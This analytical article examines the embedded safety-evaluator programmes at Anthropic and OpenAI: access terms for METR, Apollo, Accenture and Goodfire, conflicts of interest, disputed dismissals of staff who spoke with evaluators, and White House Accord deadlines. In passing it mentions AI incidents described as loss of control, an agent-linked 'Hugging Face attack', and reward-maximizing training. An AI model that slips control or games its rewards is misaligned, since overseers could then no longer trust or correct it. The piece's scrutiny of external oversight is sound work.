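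| Funding | Anthropic pays Accenture; nonprofits in other pilots under discussion would use their own money | OpenAI provides tools and computing power for Apollo's and Transluce's tests |
| Possible conflicts of interest | Accenture and Anthropic run a joint business group | OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion |

### Whether OpenAI has kept Altman's promise

Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's agreements because the evaluators are credible and the company signed voluntarily, but he argues that the agreements fall well short of what Altman promised. The projects are short pilots, and the evaluators can talk only to some employees and can't read the company's internal Slack messages. Mowshowitz thinks an embedded evaluator's main purpose is to check whether a company follows its own safety practices and commitments, and none of the four projects does this at OpenAI.

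Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, makes a similar complaint in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Von Arx says that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that those conversations matter because employees can point out what an assessor has missed. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them.

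The rules also limit how Apollo can use what it hears. If an engineer tells Apollo that a safety monitor was off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The records that would prove it may be outside the agreed scope. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation. Gaby Raila, a spokesperson, said the company expects to deepen its relationships with assessors and share what it learns. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's frontier assurance work, said OpenAI was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

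Mowshowitz is right about the current terms. The clearest evidence is METR's access, because METR works with both companies. Its staff can use most of the systems that Anthropic's own risk assessors use, but its first assessment at OpenAI covers a single training run, within which METR can set its own priorities. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was narrower than METR had proposed. Anthropic had announced its terms a month earlier and OpenAI could have copied them, so the lack of an industry standard doesn't explain the difference.

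Altman didn't say when OpenAI would grant employee-like access, so the company could still keep his promise in a later phase. The programme is also much bigger than the summer trial. Two researchers for three weeks is 6 person-weeks, while six people for four months is about 104, assuming they all work full time. OpenAI has carried out a smaller commitment than the one it announced, but the assessments are real, so it isn't decoupling its policy from its practice in the usual sense.

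The Accord may have made it easier for OpenAI to do less. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company saying the assessments "also support our commitments under the White House Accord". Mowshowitz thinks they plausibly do, and points out that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's promise. A company that has made two promises can choose which one to be judged by, and the Accord commits OpenAI to less than Altman's promise did. A government's endorsement can therefore spread a norm to more companies while weakening it at a company that had promised more.

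ITPro concludes that political pressure forced OpenAI to act, which goes further than the company's own statement. California sued OpenAI in the week of the announcement, citing 80 incidents that it described as a loss of control. The lawsuit may have affected how OpenAI presented the programme, but it can't be the reason the programme exists, since OpenAI had said in October that it was finalising the contracts. Altman's promise and the Accord both came before the October statement. OpenAI probably began negotiating because of the promise, and it may have settled for narrower terms because of the Accord.

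Apollo Research calls the project a pilot "towards embedded evaluations", which suggests that it doesn't think OpenAI has embedded evaluations yet. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo says that its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly was an essential part of the deal. Nightingale's researchers think the limits may prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). If that happens, Apollo can at least tell the public which questions it couldn't answer and why.

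### Money, secrets and dismissals

An evaluator that depends on a developer for money or business has a reason to judge it leniently. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture doesn't meet this standard. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work, and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025.

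Anthropic's rules make Accenture an awkward choice of evaluator. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company wants evaluators who own no part of it and don't depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough that losing Anthropic's fees might do it little harm, but it still has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. In October Anthropic said its partnerships with evaluators other than METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. If Accenture later receives METR's level of access, its conflict of interest will matter more.

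OpenAI has a similar problem with Goodfire. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying the company but that Goodfire turned it down because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. Mowshowitz still thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, since OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for its findings.

Developers worry that evaluators might carry trade secrets to a rival. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so an indiscreet employee could do a lot of damage. METR's team at Anthropic has signed binding agreements, and even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture for the same reason, though Clubic reports that it generally tries to share these details, after internal approval, when an assessment needs them.

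These precautions can't fully separate trade secrets from evidence about safety. For example, knowing how much computing power a company uses for reinforcement learning could help a rival copy its methods, but it could also help an evaluator judge how heavily the company has trained a model to maximize reward. Anthropic's heavy redactions to METR's October assessment are an example of this conflict. A right to publish without approval is less useful if the developer can remove the evidence behind a conclusion, although METR can at least disagree publicly.

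The most serious dispute so far concerns employees who talk to outside evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information", according to CNBC. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the company dismissed them because of how they had communicated with evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. OpenAI disputed this description and said it remained committed to embedding external assessors.

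All three had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, according to Mowshowitz, and they see the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. Balesni recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access after Altman had promised them employee-like access. The three know the subject well, but they also have a grievance against OpenAI. It may have had a good reason to dismiss them, since an evaluation programme can't work if employees decide for themselves which secrets to share.

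Outsiders don't have enough evidence to say which account is right. Either way, employees have seen three colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute about sensitive information, and they may now avoid outside assessors even when the rules allow a conversation. The list of approved employees makes this worse, because anyone not on it has to draw attention to themselves to speak with an assessor. OpenAI could reduce the fear by publishing clear rules on what employees may tell assessors and promising not to punish anyone who follows them.

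Even with better access, embedded evaluators may miss a danger that the company hasn't noticed, though they can tell the public whether it is hiding one it knows about. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make test results informative about how a model behaves in other settings. After the Hugging Face investigation, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, said researchers lacked good ways to understand what large groups of agents are doing and trying to achieve.

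### Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia

The other four signatories have endorsed a weaker promise than Anthropic's or OpenAI's. Google and Meta have some experience with outside evaluators, since both let METR assess their internal models in February and March. Zuckerberg called the Accord "a significant positive step" and said it should give people more confidence in each company's technology.

Some large companies didn't sign, including Microsoft and Amazon, although Satya Nadella (Microsoft's chief executive) and Jeff Bezos (Amazon's founder) attended the White House lunch. Not signing doesn't mean a company opposes outside evaluation, and Nadella had publicly supported independent auditors earlier in September.

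The government has since made the Accord more specific. Officials met all six companies on 3 December, with SpaceX representing xAI. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the dates that the White House announced:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
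| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls, and aim for an independent board committee to meet and review compliance |

Anthropic and OpenAI can probably meet the White House deadline for auditors with the agreements they already have. If Google, Meta, xAI or Nvidia hires an auditor by the end of December, that deadline will be enough to explain it, just as the Paris deadline explained most of the safety frameworks of February 2025. The terms of any such agreement will be better evidence of Anthropic's influence. The Accord doesn't call for companies to give evaluators employee-like access or let them publish without approval, so a company that does both is more likely to be following Anthropic's example. Even then, the company might have agreed because METR or another evaluator insists on the same terms everywhere it works.
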